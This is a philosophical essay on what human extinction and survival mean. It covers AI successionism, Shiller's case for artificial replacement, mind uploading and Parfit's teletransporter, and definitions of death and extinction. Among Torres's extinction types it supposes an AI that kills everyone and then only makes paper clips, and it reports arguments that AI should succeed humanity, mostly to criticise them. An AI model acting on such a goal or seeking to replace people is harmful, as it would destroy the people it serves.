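The roboticist Hans Moravec popularised the comparison with children in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes a passage in which he says our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" by producing the machines that will replace us. He welcomed this because he thought the "children of our minds" would flourish in a life after biology. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) still uses the phrase, and describes a Silicon Valley dinner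 where the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about procreating biologically.

The economist Robin Hanson used Moravec's phrase in the title of his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He wrote that future AIs with human-level abilities are "literally our descendants", and that fighting them because they are strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake".

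Hanson set out his reasoning in a blog post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* He says that Darwin's theory applies beyond biology, wherever things tend to cause similar things that have the same tendency. Those later things are descendants in the technical sense. Inheritance can happen through DNA or through culture, which Hanson thinks has driven most human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years. He counts AIs as our descendants because they are inheriting nearly all of our culture that they can. He adds that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals who live alongside them, however similar, and indulgent towards descendants, however different, and he concludes that we should indulge AIs.

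Hanson accepts that if you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles the same way, their movements are technically your descendants. A novel you write is also your descendant, and so are the authors it influences. He thinks descendants deserve more care if they inherit more of your features, need your support more, do less harm to your other descendants and are more likely to reproduce and spread. He expects advanced AIs to do well by these standards.

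*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics, the study of how ideas spread and evolve, accuses Hanson of a basic failure to distinguish between inheriting genes and inheriting culture. A reader who commented on Hanson's own post objected to his use of the word "descendant", writing that very few evolutionary biologists would agree with such a stretched meaning, because in their field a descendant is biological offspring, or the offspring of such offspring.

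The commenter cites no biologists, and scholars do speak of descent outside genetics. Linguists say that French descends from Latin, and Darwin compared the evolution of languages with that of species. But the comparison with languages also shows the flaw in Hanson's conclusion. Someone who learns French does not become a descendant of the Romans, and likewise an AI's English may descend from ours without the AI descending from us.

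Another weakness is the step from calling something a descendant to caring about it as one. Several readers told Hanson that people care about biological descendants because of instinct and tradition, or care about particular people they know, and that such attachments do not transfer to anything that happens to fit a broader definition. The argument about art and science made the same equivocation. Here, "we indulge our descendants" is true of children, but AIs are our descendants, if at all, in a sense that also covers pebbles.

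The theory of evolution also gives us no reason to indulge AIs. A gene that led people to favour machines over their own children would tend to die out, since the machines would not carry it. Hanson can reply that a culture that favoured AIs might spread, but that would be a prediction about which habits will become common, not a reason to adopt them. His contrast between descendants and rivals is also too sharp. The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1974 that parents and offspring have conflicting evolutionary interests, because each child benefits from taking more than it is in the parents' interest to give. People who fear AI are usually afraid that it will kill them, and they would resist being killed by their own children too.

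### Whether some AIs could be "us"

The philosopher Sauchelli writes in *Philosophy of AI* that we care about humanity's survival at least partly because it is our survival. He therefore thinks we should first ask what kind of thing each of us is, and then whether an AI could be that kind of thing.

Sauchelli compares two popular answers to the question of what we are. Animalists hold that we are human organisms, while supporters of the psychological approach hold that we are minds, which happen to depend on organisms. Neither view easily fits existential risk as many writers understand it, because those writers want "us" to include our evolved descendants but exclude dangerous machines. To meet both requirements, he considers defining "us" as *Homo sapiens* and any other biological organisms properly related to it, whether by ancestry alone or by ancestry and culture.

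Animalists can adopt that definition if they drop the requirement that we belong to our present species. But suppose the environment collapses, and people survive only by gradually replacing everything except the upper parts of their brains with artificial material. An animalist would have to say that a successful operation had made us extinct. Sauchelli suspects that many people who work on existential risk would disagree. If so, they seem to believe that we are minds, and they should stop describing the threat as one to members of *Homo sapiens*.

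If we are minds, whether an AI could be one of us depends on what a mind needs. On some theories, consciousness requires biological material such as a nervous system, so an ordinary computer could never be one of us. On functionalist theories, a mind depends on how mental states work together, whatever the system is made of, so an AI with the right states could count as one of us. Sauchelli imagines a pandemic that kills every *Homo sapiens* through no fault of such AIs, or an environmental disaster from which they try and fail to save the species. On the functionalist view, some of us would have survived in either case.

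He does not say that this will happen. He doubts that present AI systems could be some of us, because he is not convinced that the laws of nature allow our kind of consciousness in digital form. He also says that AIs may deserve moral consideration without being human, as some animals do.

If having the right kind of mind is enough to count as one of "us", as the functionalist version holds, then any aliens with such minds already count, and "we" would survive on their planet even if a plague killed every human. This should trouble functionalists. To avoid it, they have to require a connection with human beings as well, and must then choose among the relations in the table. Counting AIs as "us" also wouldn't make it acceptable for them to kill humans. If half of humanity murdered the other half, humanity would survive, but the murders would still be wrong.

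### A clever species that evolves after us

Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" excludes aliens but includes any new intelligent species that evolves on Earth. If a plague killed everyone next year and the descendants of raccoons built cities thirty million years later, intelligent life from Earth would be flourishing. Yet in a 2009 passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, Bostrom says that the fate of such a substitute species would not strictly be part of humanity's future. A new intelligent species could also evolve on Earth without human extinction, if people had moved to other planets.

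This is why *Are existential risks just about humanity*, by Convergence Analysis, prefers "humanity or its descendants". Ord uses nearly the same words in *The Precipice*. The paper also considers defining an existential catastrophe by the loss of potential value in the whole universe. It rejects this definition because raccoons or aliens might create value without us, so the death of every human might not count as an existential catastrophe. Under the preferred wording, an existential catastrophe might not be so terrible overall if others would create as much value in our place. The paper accepts this drawback, partly to keep to established usage.

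The choice of phrase can change a probability. Suppose there is a 5% risk of a plague that kills everyone, and a 20% chance that another intelligent species would evolve afterwards. The risk to humanity and its descendants is 5%, but the risk to intelligent life from Earth is 4%, a figure nobody could check for millions of years.

"Humanity or its descendants" is the better phrase for most purposes, but it leaves unclear whether AIs count as descendants. The group puts "descendants" in quotation marks when it expands Ord's definition. A reader who agrees with Hanson will include machines, but a biologist probably will not.

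### Shiller's argument for replacing ourselves

Some philosophers accept that artificial successors would not be human and argue that we should make way for them anyway. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in *Bioethics*, gives the clearest case. The argument runs as follows, with the third and fifth premises made explicit.

1. If we can make the world much better for future generations without giving up much ourselves, morally we have a strong reason to do it.
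2. Before very long, we will probably be able to build artificially intelligent creatures and to choose all their physical and psychological traits.
3. We could choose traits that would give these creatures better lives than future humans would have.
4. Resources are finite, and those that would support human beings could do more good if we spent them on artificial creatures.
5. Replacing ourselves would cost us comparatively little.
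6. So we should engineer our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to the artificial creatures.

Shiller describes replacing humans with artificial beings as choosing to have artificial children rather than natural ones. Nobody would have to die early. People would stop having babies and would build, and perhaps raise, these successors instead.

Premise 1 sounds like common sense because we usually think of improving the world for people who will live in it anyway. Here, the future humans would never exist, and different beings would enjoy the better world instead. Someone could care a great deal about leaving a good world to their grandchildren without seeing that as a reason to have none.

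Premise 4 also supports a policy that nearly everyone rejects. Some human families could turn the same resources into happier lives than others could, perhaps because their children inherit better health. By the same reasoning, the other families would have a reason to stop having children. Shiller might answer that the gain from artificial creatures would be far larger, but then he would need to say how large a gain has to be. Premise 5 is doubtful too, since many people would regard having no human children or grandchildren as one of the greatest losses of their lives. And if the artificial creatures turned out to feel nothing, premise 3 would be false, and we would have given up having children and left a planet on which nobody was living a good life.

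### The dispute over AI succession

Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, groups Shiller with several technologists and calls their shared view "pro-extinctionism". Torres says pro-extinctionists use two "linguistic tricks" to pass for opponents of extinction. They define "humanity" to include posthuman descendants, and they object only to final extinction, in which our species dies out and leaves no successors. Many people will therefore agree that we must avoid human extinction without realising that the speaker would let *Homo sapiens* disappear.

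Shiller calls for our extinction in plain words, so the charge of concealment does not fit. The word "trick" is also unfair to Ord and Bostrom, who state their wide definitions openly. But Torres is right about the effect on listeners, since a definition in a book does not help someone who hears only the slogan.

Some of the people Torres criticises have become more outspoken. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (training AI systems by trial and error), said that biological extinction was not the point and that our understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio replied that people like Sutton and Page were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that he would like to see this criminalised.

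Vox calls people with such views "AI successionists", though not all of them use the name. In September 2025 its reporter attended an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor", with staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the audience. The organiser, Dan Faggella, said that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He said that humanity carries it like a torch, and asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with that.

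The torch comparison works only if the successor is conscious. If it isn't, the handover would end the consciousness it was meant to pass on, and the successor would experience nothing. Faggella's own argument therefore gives him a strong reason not to hurry.

The Vox reporter objects that things are valuable only to someone, not from a cosmic vantage point, and that "we're valuable to us". This is close to Williams's defence of a human point of view. The objection gives us a reason to refuse to be replaced, but it doesn't show that the existence of conscious AIs would be worthless, since they would presumably be valuable to themselves too. The reporter also grants that *Homo sapiens* has always been changing, and doubts that we can decide which changes to accept by relying on a humanism that values people only as they are now.

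*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a different sort of criticism by explaining why the idea appeals to people close to AI development. It argues that they suspect their work is dangerous but want to believe that they are heroes and that the future will be good, and that seeing AI as our rightful heir resolves this tension. This may well be true of some believers, but a comforting idea can also be correct, so the explanation does not weaken Faggella's and Shiller's arguments.

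Torres (2026) says in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label "AI successionism" is too narrow because it hides people who want *Homo sapiens* to give way to transformed versions of ourselves rather than to separate machines. The two camps disagree about how a successor must be related to us. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, seems to belong to the camp that favors transformed humans. According to Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, he wrote in 2017 that we will be the first species to design our own descendants, and that we can either fade away after starting digital intelligence or merge with it.

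Torres also distinguishes people who want posthumans to replace us from people who want them to live beside us. Torres considers coexistence implausible, because biological humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that the posthumans wanted. This prediction depends on much the same premise as Shiller's recommendation. The premise is questionable, because the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and a civilisation that could collect the rest might give up very little by leaving us the planet. But it might not be willing to give up even that, since people have wiped out other species for smaller gains.

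In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many people took Musk to mean that AI should replace our species, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. The post does not mention what should happen to humans afterwards, so Musk could want them to travel with the machines, stay on Earth or disappear.

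## Defining death and survival for a person and for humanity

People could travel with the machines by becoming uploads. Torres reports that Sam Altman has signed up with Nectome, a startup that would preserve his brain when he dies so that someone can upload it later. The investor Peter Thiel told The New York Times that he would rather have his body than just a computer program that simulated him. Altman seems to regard uploading as a way to go on living, but Thiel apparently doesn't. If everyone uploaded, whether nobody or all eight billion people died would depend on which of them is right.

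### Four definitions of a person's death

Doctors rarely had to choose a definition of death before the 1950s, because someone whose heart, lungs or brain failed soon lost the other two as well. Mechanical ventilators then let doctors keep blood and oxygen moving through patients whose brains had permanently stopped working. Whether such a patient is dead depends partly on whether we are human organisms, as animalists believe, or minds.

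*The Definition of Death*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the circulatory definition of death with its rivals. Under the circulatory definition, people die when their circulation and breathing stop irreversibly. Under the whole-brain definition, they die when every function of the brain stops irreversibly, even if a ventilator keeps the heart supplied with oxygen. The American legal standard accepts whichever comes first, but New Jersey lets people opt out of the brain test. Doctors in California declared Jahi McMath dead in 2013 because of the state of her brain, and doctors in New Jersey declared her dead again in 2018 on circulatory grounds.

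Many philosophers prefer a third definition, under which death is the irreversible loss of the capacity for consciousness. Someone who breathes unaided but can never again have any experience is dead by this definition. No country has adopted it in law, and doctors have no validated test for it.

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed a fourth definition in a 1992 paper on cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them. He restates it in *Information-Theoretic Death*. By this definition, a person is dead only when the structures that encode their memory and personality are so badly disrupted that nobody could recover them, even in principle. Merkle draws an analogy with a computer that stops working after it falls from a seventh-floor window, though the contents of its disk may be intact. By this definition, a person may not be dead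 until several hours after their heart stops, but someone who has been cremated is certainly dead.

Suppose a machine destroys a woman's brain while scanning it, and a computer then runs an emulation of it. She is dead by the circulatory and whole-brain definitions. People who define death by consciousness would disagree with each other. Those who believe that we are brains, or parts of brains, would say that she died. Those who believe that we are persons with self-awareness and reason could say that she is alive if the emulation is conscious and is her, but their definition does not help us decide whether it is her. By Merkle's definition she is alive, because the scan preserved her memory and personality.

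Merkle's definition would also count her as alive if the emulation stayed on a disk and nobody ever ran it. If everyone on Earth were stored this way, with nobody left to switch the computer on, no one would be dead by this definition, even though no one would ever think or feel anything again.

A dispute about organ donation suggests how to treat a population stored on disks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surgeons usually wait five minutes after a donor's pulse stops before removing organs. Doctors could sometimes restart the circulation, but they have agreed not to, so the loss is permanent without being strictly irreversible. Critics object that a person whom doctors could still revive is not dead. Whatever the right answer for donors, permanence seems the better test for the population on disks, because it makes no difference that someone could in principle revive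 them if there will never be anyone to do it.

### The teletransporter and the divided brain

The best-known argument about whether a copy could be the same person as the original comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man enters a cubicle on Earth and presses a button. A scanner records the state of every cell in his brain and body while destroying them, and radios the information to Mars. A machine there builds an exact copy from new matter, including the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. The copy seems to remember the man's life and believes he is the man. Some people consider this the fastest way to travel, while others think the man dies.

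Parfit distinguishes two kinds of sameness. Two white billiard balls may be qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it looks different but is numerically identical to the ball it was before, meaning it is the same ball. When we worry about whether we will survive, we are worrying about numerical identity.

On a later trip, a new scanner leaves the traveller's brain and body in place but damages his heart, which will fail within a few days. He talks by video to his copy on Mars, who promises to love his wife, look after his children and finish his book. The traveller and his copy are clearly two people. If the copy is not the traveller in this case, it is hard to see how destroying the traveller a few days earlier would have made the copy him.

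Parfit, in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, also imagines a range of operations. In the first, surgeons replace 1% of your cells with exact duplicates, and in the last they replace all of them, which amounts to teletransportation. You would survive the first. If you would not survive the last, there seems to be some percentage at which a few more cells make the difference between life and death. Nobody could discover this percentage, because whoever woke up would always believe that they were you. Parfit concludes that no such threshold exists. In the middle cases, we can know exactly how many cells the surgeons replaced and how alike the two people are, and whether the result is "really" you is then only a question about words. He compares this to a case where a club stops meeting and, years later, there is a club with the same name and rules. We can know everything that happened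 without deciding whether it is the same club.

His other main case is division. Surgeons divide your brain and put each half into a different body, and both people wake with your memories and character. The argument then goes roughly as follows.

1. If only one half had survived the operation, you would have survived too, since people can live with half a brain.
2. The two people lead separate lives, so they cannot both be you.
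3. Neither has a better claim than the other, so neither is you.
4. But your relation to each of them is just what it would have been if the other half had been lost, and that was as good as survival.
5. So you can have what matters in survival without being identical to anyone who exists afterwards.

Parfit thinks that what matters in survival is a relation he calls R. The lecture notes *What Matters in Survival* define it as psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. Roughly, R holds between you and a future person if that person has your memories, intentions and character because you had them.

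This argument does not by itself show that uploading is as good as survival. Parfit (1993) acknowledged that someone could accept it and still think it matters greatly that enough of your brain goes on existing. Each person in the division case has half your brain, but an upload has none of it. To cover uploads, Parfit needs his further claim that the cause of the continuity is unimportant. He argues that if we have no soul or separate self, the traveller to Mars loses only the usual cause of continuity. That is a good reply to people who fear losing a soul, but it is less convincing to someone who cares about the brain itself, as an art collector may want the original painting and refuse a perfect copy.

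The traveller's copy is also made of flesh and blood, so he is presumably conscious, whereas an upload might not be. In the definition that Finneron-Burns quotes, Bostrom says that a successful upload would preserve consciousness. But we couldn't tell whether an upload was successful by questioning it, because an emulation that felt nothing might give the same answers as a conscious one.

### The objection that uploads can be copied

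Torres argues that an upload could not be you, because anyone could copy the program and run it twice. If both copies were you, you could be in France and China at the same time. If one copy then died, you would be both alive and dead. Torres concludes that selves cannot be duplicated in this way, so uploading a mind is not the same as uploading a self. Torres also quotes the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls uploading "a very technologically sophisticated" form of suicide.

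The argument shows that two copies cannot both be you, but not that a single upload isn't you, because something that can be copied may never be. Brains could in principle be divided too, and we do not conclude that nobody survives from one week to the next. People who think that survival depends on having the same brain handle division by requiring that the continuity not branch. Supporters of uploading could add the same condition and say that an upload is you as long as there is only one. Awkwardly, a technician who started a second copy in another building would then end your life without touching the first.

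Parfit avoids this problem by accepting much of the objection. He agrees that if there are two copies, neither is you, and you have ceased to exist. But he denies that this is the kind of loss we fear in death, because you would have the relation that matters with both copies. He calls the prospect "about as good" as ordinary survival and says the same of the traveller with the failing heart.

Many people will find the second of these claims hard to believe. If a scan left you unharmed, you would probably not let the technician kill you just because your upload was already running. The traveller in Parfit's story gets only a little comfort from his copy's promises. But Torres's argument concerns identity, so it does not refute Parfit's claim about what matters. Someone who accepts Parfit's view should tell the public that if everyone made several uploads of themselves, everyone would die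 and this would be about as good as going on living, rather than that nobody would die.

### How the death of people differs from the end of humanity

Whether humanity survives is a separate question from whether each person survives, and the answers can combine in four ways.

| | Humanity survives | Humanity ends |
|---|---|---|
| **The people now alive survive** | Nobody dies, but nobody is born | Everyone uploads, and the process destroys their bodies |
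| **The people now alive die** | Everyone dies in turn, and their children replace them | Something kills everyone |

The table assumes that "humanity" means *Homo sapiens* and that people survive uploading. If uploading kills them, it belongs at the bottom right, with the massacre. If people survive it and "humanity" includes uploads, it belongs at the top left. If it kills them but "humanity" includes uploads, it belongs at the bottom left, because the uploads would replace the dead much as children replace their parents. A forecaster who says only that everybody will upload hasn't said whether anyone will die or whether humanity will end.

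The bottom left also describes the ordinary course of history. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity does not go extinct, many of them horribly and before their time. The main difference from extinction seems to be that other people will survive them. Almost everyone now alive will be dead in 120 years, so humanity can lose about eight billion people and continue. Humanity could also end without anyone dying early if nobody had any more children.

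Nobody could have children in the top-left case either, but humanity would survive because nobody would die. Medicine would have to stop ageing as well as disease, and people would have to avoid fatal accidents, since every death would permanently shrink the population.

### Generations that know nothing of one another

Children usually inherit a language, skills and stories along with their genes. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) tests whether humanity needs this inheritance by imagining generations that each start from scratch, unaware that anyone came before them. Finneron-Burns quotes his list of what makes humanity special, which includes language, rational thought, art, scientific knowledge and a "sense of history". The people Frick imagines could have most of these, but their history would begin with their own generation.

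The case is harder to construct than it sounds. Babies cannot raise themselves, so machines might have to raise each generation in isolation and tell it nothing about the previous one. But if the machines taught the children to speak, they would also pass on a good deal of culture.

Memory raises a similar problem for individuals. The philosopher John Locke suggested that remembering our past experiences makes us the same people over time. Parfit finds memory alone an implausible criterion, and points out that most people with amnesia forget their past lives but still know how to speak or swim. We would say they have survived. A society that lost its records but kept its languages and crafts would be similar, but Frick's generations have lost the crafts too.

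If humanity needed cultural continuity to survive, it would go extinct every few decades in Frick's scenario, even though every generation had healthy children. That seems wrong, because a generation that dug up its predecessors' letters would be reading the words of its own ancestors, and it could learn their songs and mathematics and carry on from there. Descent therefore seems to be enough for humanity to survive, and the loss of culture is better described as a terrible thing that has happened to humanity than as its extinction. Frick can accept this, because he claims only that much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost.

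Uploads could keep all our memories and culture without descending from us through parents and children, the reverse of descendants who lose our culture. Anyone who thinks humanity's survival requires both descent and culture has to say that humanity ends in both cases.

### A model with two kinds of risk

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) write in *The Paradox of Doom* that humans "had better not all die on the same day". They model how much the risk of one's own death and the risk of human extinction should each make people prefer benefits now to benefits later.

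The model divides time into equal steps, which we can take to be years. Every person has the same chance *m* of dying each year, whatever their age. Humanity has a constant chance *M* of going extinct each year, in which case everyone dies at once. People have children at a constant rate *b*. They discount the future (give later benefits less weight) only because nobody may be there to enjoy them.

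A selfish person has to escape both risks to enjoy anything next year, and it makes no difference to her which one kills her. A dynasty, a family line that values its descendants' enjoyment as much as its own, also gains from births. If births exactly replace deaths, *m* drops out of the calculation but *M* remains. The model also includes the "selfish gene" perspective, named after Richard Dawkins's book, in which births make up for only part of the loss because a child carries only about half of a parent's genes. The number α, between 0 and 1, represents how much of the genome is passed on.

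The last column below is an illustration with a constant population, *m* at 1%, *M* at 0.1% and α at one half.

| Point of view | Weight on next year | Same weight if population is constant | Weight on a benefit in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish person | (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*) | (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*) | 33% |
| Selfish gene | (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)(1 + *b*)^α | (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)^(1 − α) | 55% |
| Dynasty | (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)(1 + *b*) | 1 − *M* | 90% |

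If the individual risk rises by one percentage point, so that *m* is 2%, and births keep pace, the dynasty's figure stays at 90%. If the extinction risk rises by one point instead, the dynasty's figure falls to 33%. The selfish person's figure falls to 12% in either case.

In a population of eight billion, each of these changes adds roughly 80 million expected deaths in the first year. Under the individual risk, about 80 million more people die, but births continue. The added extinction risk has a 99% chance of killing nobody and a 1% chance of killing everyone, which would end all births. We therefore cannot use total expected deaths to judge how much danger humanity is in.

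Births offset deaths only for the dynasty or the gene. In the model, a child's enjoyment replaces the parent's, but the dead parent gets nothing in return. Adding up deaths is a sensible way to measure how many people a disaster would kill, and each death matters as much in a large population as in a small one.

The paradox in the title is that people who come to believe extinction is more likely should become less patient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for people who believe that a particular measure would lower the risk. These people could approve the measure and become more patient at the same time. The exception is large because hardly anyone would fund prevention that they expected to fail.

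Part of the paradox remains. Halving a constant extinction risk of 0.2% a year raises humanity's expected survival time from about 500 years to about 1,000, while halving a risk of 2% a year raises it only from about 50 to about 100. The same proportional cut adds fewer expected years when the risk is higher, although it might also take fewer resources.

The size of *M* depends on which successors a dynasty counts as its heirs. A dynasty that accepts uploads can leave mass uploading out of *M*, but one that cares only about *Homo sapiens* has to include it.

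## Defining when extinction has happened

A yearly chance of extinction makes sense only if extinction can be dated to a particular year. Biologists usually say that a species becomes extinct when its last member dies. The IPBES glossary entry *extinction*, from the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature, also applies this test to local populations and whole groups of species. Under this test, if a plague killed everyone except an elderly hermit on an island, humans would not be extinct until the hermit died.

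### How biologists decide that a species has gone

People rarely see the last member of a species die, so biologists also need a rule for when the evidence is sufficient to declare extinction. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which publishes the Red List of threatened species, lists a species as extinct only when there is no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died. Its assessors presume this when thorough surveys find no living individuals. The surveys must cover the places where the species lived or might live, at the right times of day and year, and last long enough for its life cycle.

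The rule is cautious because people may stop protecting a species once they believe it is extinct. Conservationists call this the Romeo error, after Romeo, who gives up on Juliet because he wrongly believes she is dead. The drawback of this caution is that extinctions are recognized late. The last known thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, died in a Tasmanian zoo in 1936, but IUCN did not list the species as extinct until 1982.

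No human could correctly declare humans extinct, because that person would still be alive. Machines that outlived us could, provided they had checked places where people might survive, such as bunkers and submarines. If nothing were left to record our extinction, it would still have happened, just as the dinosaurs went extinct long before anyone existed to notice.

### Populations that are doomed but alive

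Species usually die out in stages. Ladle, a conservation biologist, describes a familiar pattern in which numbers fall, the range shrinks and breaks up, and chance events then wipe out the remaining groups. These events may be environmental, such as a terrible winter, or genetic, as when a harmful gene becomes common because so few animals are breeding. They may also be demographic, as when all the young in a group are the same sex. The probability of this is one in four for a group with three young, but about one in 500,000 for a group with twenty.

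The last male northern white rhinoceros died in 2018, leaving two females, his daughter and granddaughter. Many people called the subspecies functionally extinct, meaning that its surviving members could not renew the population by themselves. IPBES uses the term differently, for a species so rare that it no longer has any functional importance.

Humans could be functionally extinct in one of these senses but not the other. In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), no woman has given birth for a quarter of a century. Humans still run the planet, but they cannot replace themselves, so they are functionally extinct in the first sense only. If the only people left were a few thousand healthy farmers in Tasmania, humans would be functionally extinct in the second sense only. The farmers would have almost no effect on the world's forests or climate, but their descendants might fill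 the Earth again.

If "extinct" includes doomed populations, extinction in James's novel happens when the last fertile person loses the ability to have children, which may be more than half a century before the last person dies. The earlier date is useful to someone planning a rescue, but it depends on a prediction that can be wrong. In 1980 only five black robins remained on New Zealand's Chatham Islands, and only one female was breeding successfully. There are now more than 200, all descended from her. However, conservationists helped the robins by moving their eggs into other birds' nests, and the last humans would have no such help.

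### Torres's six types of extinction

Under the last-death test, extinction need not be permanent, and it doesn't matter what comes after us. The same is true of the EA Forum's definition, the destruction of every member of *Homo sapiens*. But Torres (2025) writes in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that most people understand human extinction to mean that our species "disappears entirely and forever". Torres's book *Human Extinction* (2023) separates these ideas into six types.

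- Demographic extinction happens when the human population falls to zero, even if it later recovers. Suppose a plague kills everyone, and a century later machines thaw stored embryos, grow them in artificial wombs and raise the children. This is demographic but not terminal extinction.
- Terminal extinction happens when *Homo sapiens* disappears and never returns. Suppose genetic engineers create posthumans who do not age, and the remaining *Homo sapiens* later die out. This is terminal but not final extinction, because we have successors.
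- Final extinction is terminal extinction without successors. An asteroid that killed everyone next year would cause final extinction but not normative extinction, because there would be no successors to fall short.
- Normative extinction happens when we have successors but they lack something that they ought to have. If an AI killed everyone and then did nothing but make paper clips, this would be normative but not final extinction.
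- Phyletic extinction happens when our species evolves into another one, which is what palaeontologists call pseudoextinction. If our descendants became a wiser and kinder species, this would be phyletic but not normative extinction.
- Premature extinction happens before humanity has reached some point that it should have reached. If flourishing machines replaced us next year, many people would call our extinction premature, but it would not be final.

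The posthuman and paper clip examples come from *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023), a Salon commentary that explains the terminal, final and normative types. The table sorts six scenarios by five of the types. It leaves out demographic extinction because every scenario includes a time when no *Homo sapiens* is alive.

| Scenario | Phyletic | Terminal | Final | Normative | Premature |
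|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plague kills everyone, and machines later raise children from stored embryos | No | No | No | No | No, because humanity resumes |
| Engineered posthumans outlive the last *Homo sapiens* | No | Yes | No | Depends on what they are like | Disputed |
| An asteroid kills everyone next year | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A paper-clip AI kills everyone next year | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
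| We slowly evolve into a wiser species | Yes | Yes | No | No | Disputed |
| The last people die after the stars burn out, leaving no successors | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Every final extinction is also terminal, and every terminal extinction is also demographic. Final extinction rules out both phyletic and normative extinction, which require successors. Phyletic and normative extinction can happen together, as in Vonnegut's *Galápagos*, where our descendants evolve into small-brained swimmers. "Premature" describes the timing of an extinction, so it can apply to any type that ends humanity for good.

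The difference between terminal and final extinction depends on what counts as a successor. In the Salon article, Torres calls a successor "anything that succeeds or comes after us". Torres presumably means something that descends from us or that we made, since the literal wording would include the rats that outlive us, and final extinction would then require the death of nearly everything on Earth. Even on the narrower reading, an AI might kill everyone and break down a week later, and it seems absurd that such a brief successor could make our extinction less than final. Under a better definition, extinction would become final when no *Homo sapiens* and no successors are left, which may be later than terminal extinction.

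### Which types depend on values

A type of extinction is evaluative if two people can agree on every fact about the future, including what the successors are like and how they came to exist, and still disagree about whether it has happened.

Demographic, phyletic, terminal and final extinction count as descriptive terms once we define "species" and "successor". Two people may disagree about whether the machines' arrival was wonderful, but they will agree that the last *Homo sapiens* died on a certain day and that the machines remain.

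Whether normative extinction has happened depends on a value judgment, because Torres defines it in terms of successors lacking an attribute that "one considers to be very important". If our successors were conscious and brilliant but felt no love for one another, someone who thinks consciousness is enough would say that no normative extinction had happened, and someone who thinks love is essential would say that it had. A claim of normative extinction is therefore incomplete until we know whose standard applies. A writer can make the claim descriptive by naming the attribute, as in "extinction with unconscious successors". The two people would then be asking the same question, although scientists might not know how to test the successors for consciousness.

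The list therefore mixes both kinds. This suits a book about the ethics of extinction, where the types help to show what different people fear. It would cause problems in a forecast, because two forecasters who agree about what will happen could still give different probabilities of normative extinction.

The word's meaning also varies between authors. Mantella's *La dictadura del futuro* (2026) reduces Torres's list to two types, the end of the species and the end of whatever we value about it. The second can happen while *Homo sapiens* survives, as in the 1968 film *Planet of the Apes*. Mantella adds that climate change might leave people leading lives we would not recognise as fully human, though an anthropologist would still recognise their skeletons as human. Finneron-Burns's Stupid Virus, which takes away everyone's ability to reason, would be normative extinction for Mantella but no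 extinction at all for Torres, since the victims are not our successors. Torres's narrower meaning seems preferable because it avoids calling living humans extinct.

### How few people are too few

In the case Finneron-Burns calls Last Man Standing, the two survivors cannot rebuild the population. She asks whether this differs morally from extinction. A total utilitarian would say that it does if the survivors' lives are happy. She doubts that it would reassure people who work on existential risk to be told, "don't worry, a few happy people survived!"

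Her difficulty about how many people make up humanity combines two questions, whether the species still exists and whether it has a future. Two people are enough for the species to exist. No exact population size separates a species with a future from one without, because the chance of survival rises gradually with numbers. But researchers can estimate that chance for a population of a given size.

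In biology, the minimum viable population is the smallest population with a given chance of lasting for a given time. *The Mathematics of Extinction Across Scales*, by Carlson, Burgio and colleagues, includes population viability analysis among the basic methods for calculating extinction risk. A typical analysis simulates births, deaths and bad years many times and counts how often the population reaches zero. If 10 runs out of 1,000 end that way, the estimated risk is 1%. A 99% chance of survival for a thousand years requires more people than a 90% chance for a century.

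Torres (2025) says in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that the minimum for humans may be as low as 150 or as high as 40,000. The figures differ partly because researchers have used different methods to answer different questions.

The geneticist Ian Franklin proposed the **50/500 rule** in 1980. It uses the effective population size, *N*, which is the size of an idealised, randomly breeding population that would lose genetic variety as fast as the real one. Such a population is expected to lose 1/(2*N*) of its variety each generation. A population of two loses a quarter, and one of 50 loses 1%, a rate that animal breeders had found tolerable for a while. After 100 generations, or about 2,500 years for humans, the population of 50 would have lost 63% of its variety, and one of 500 would have lost 10%.

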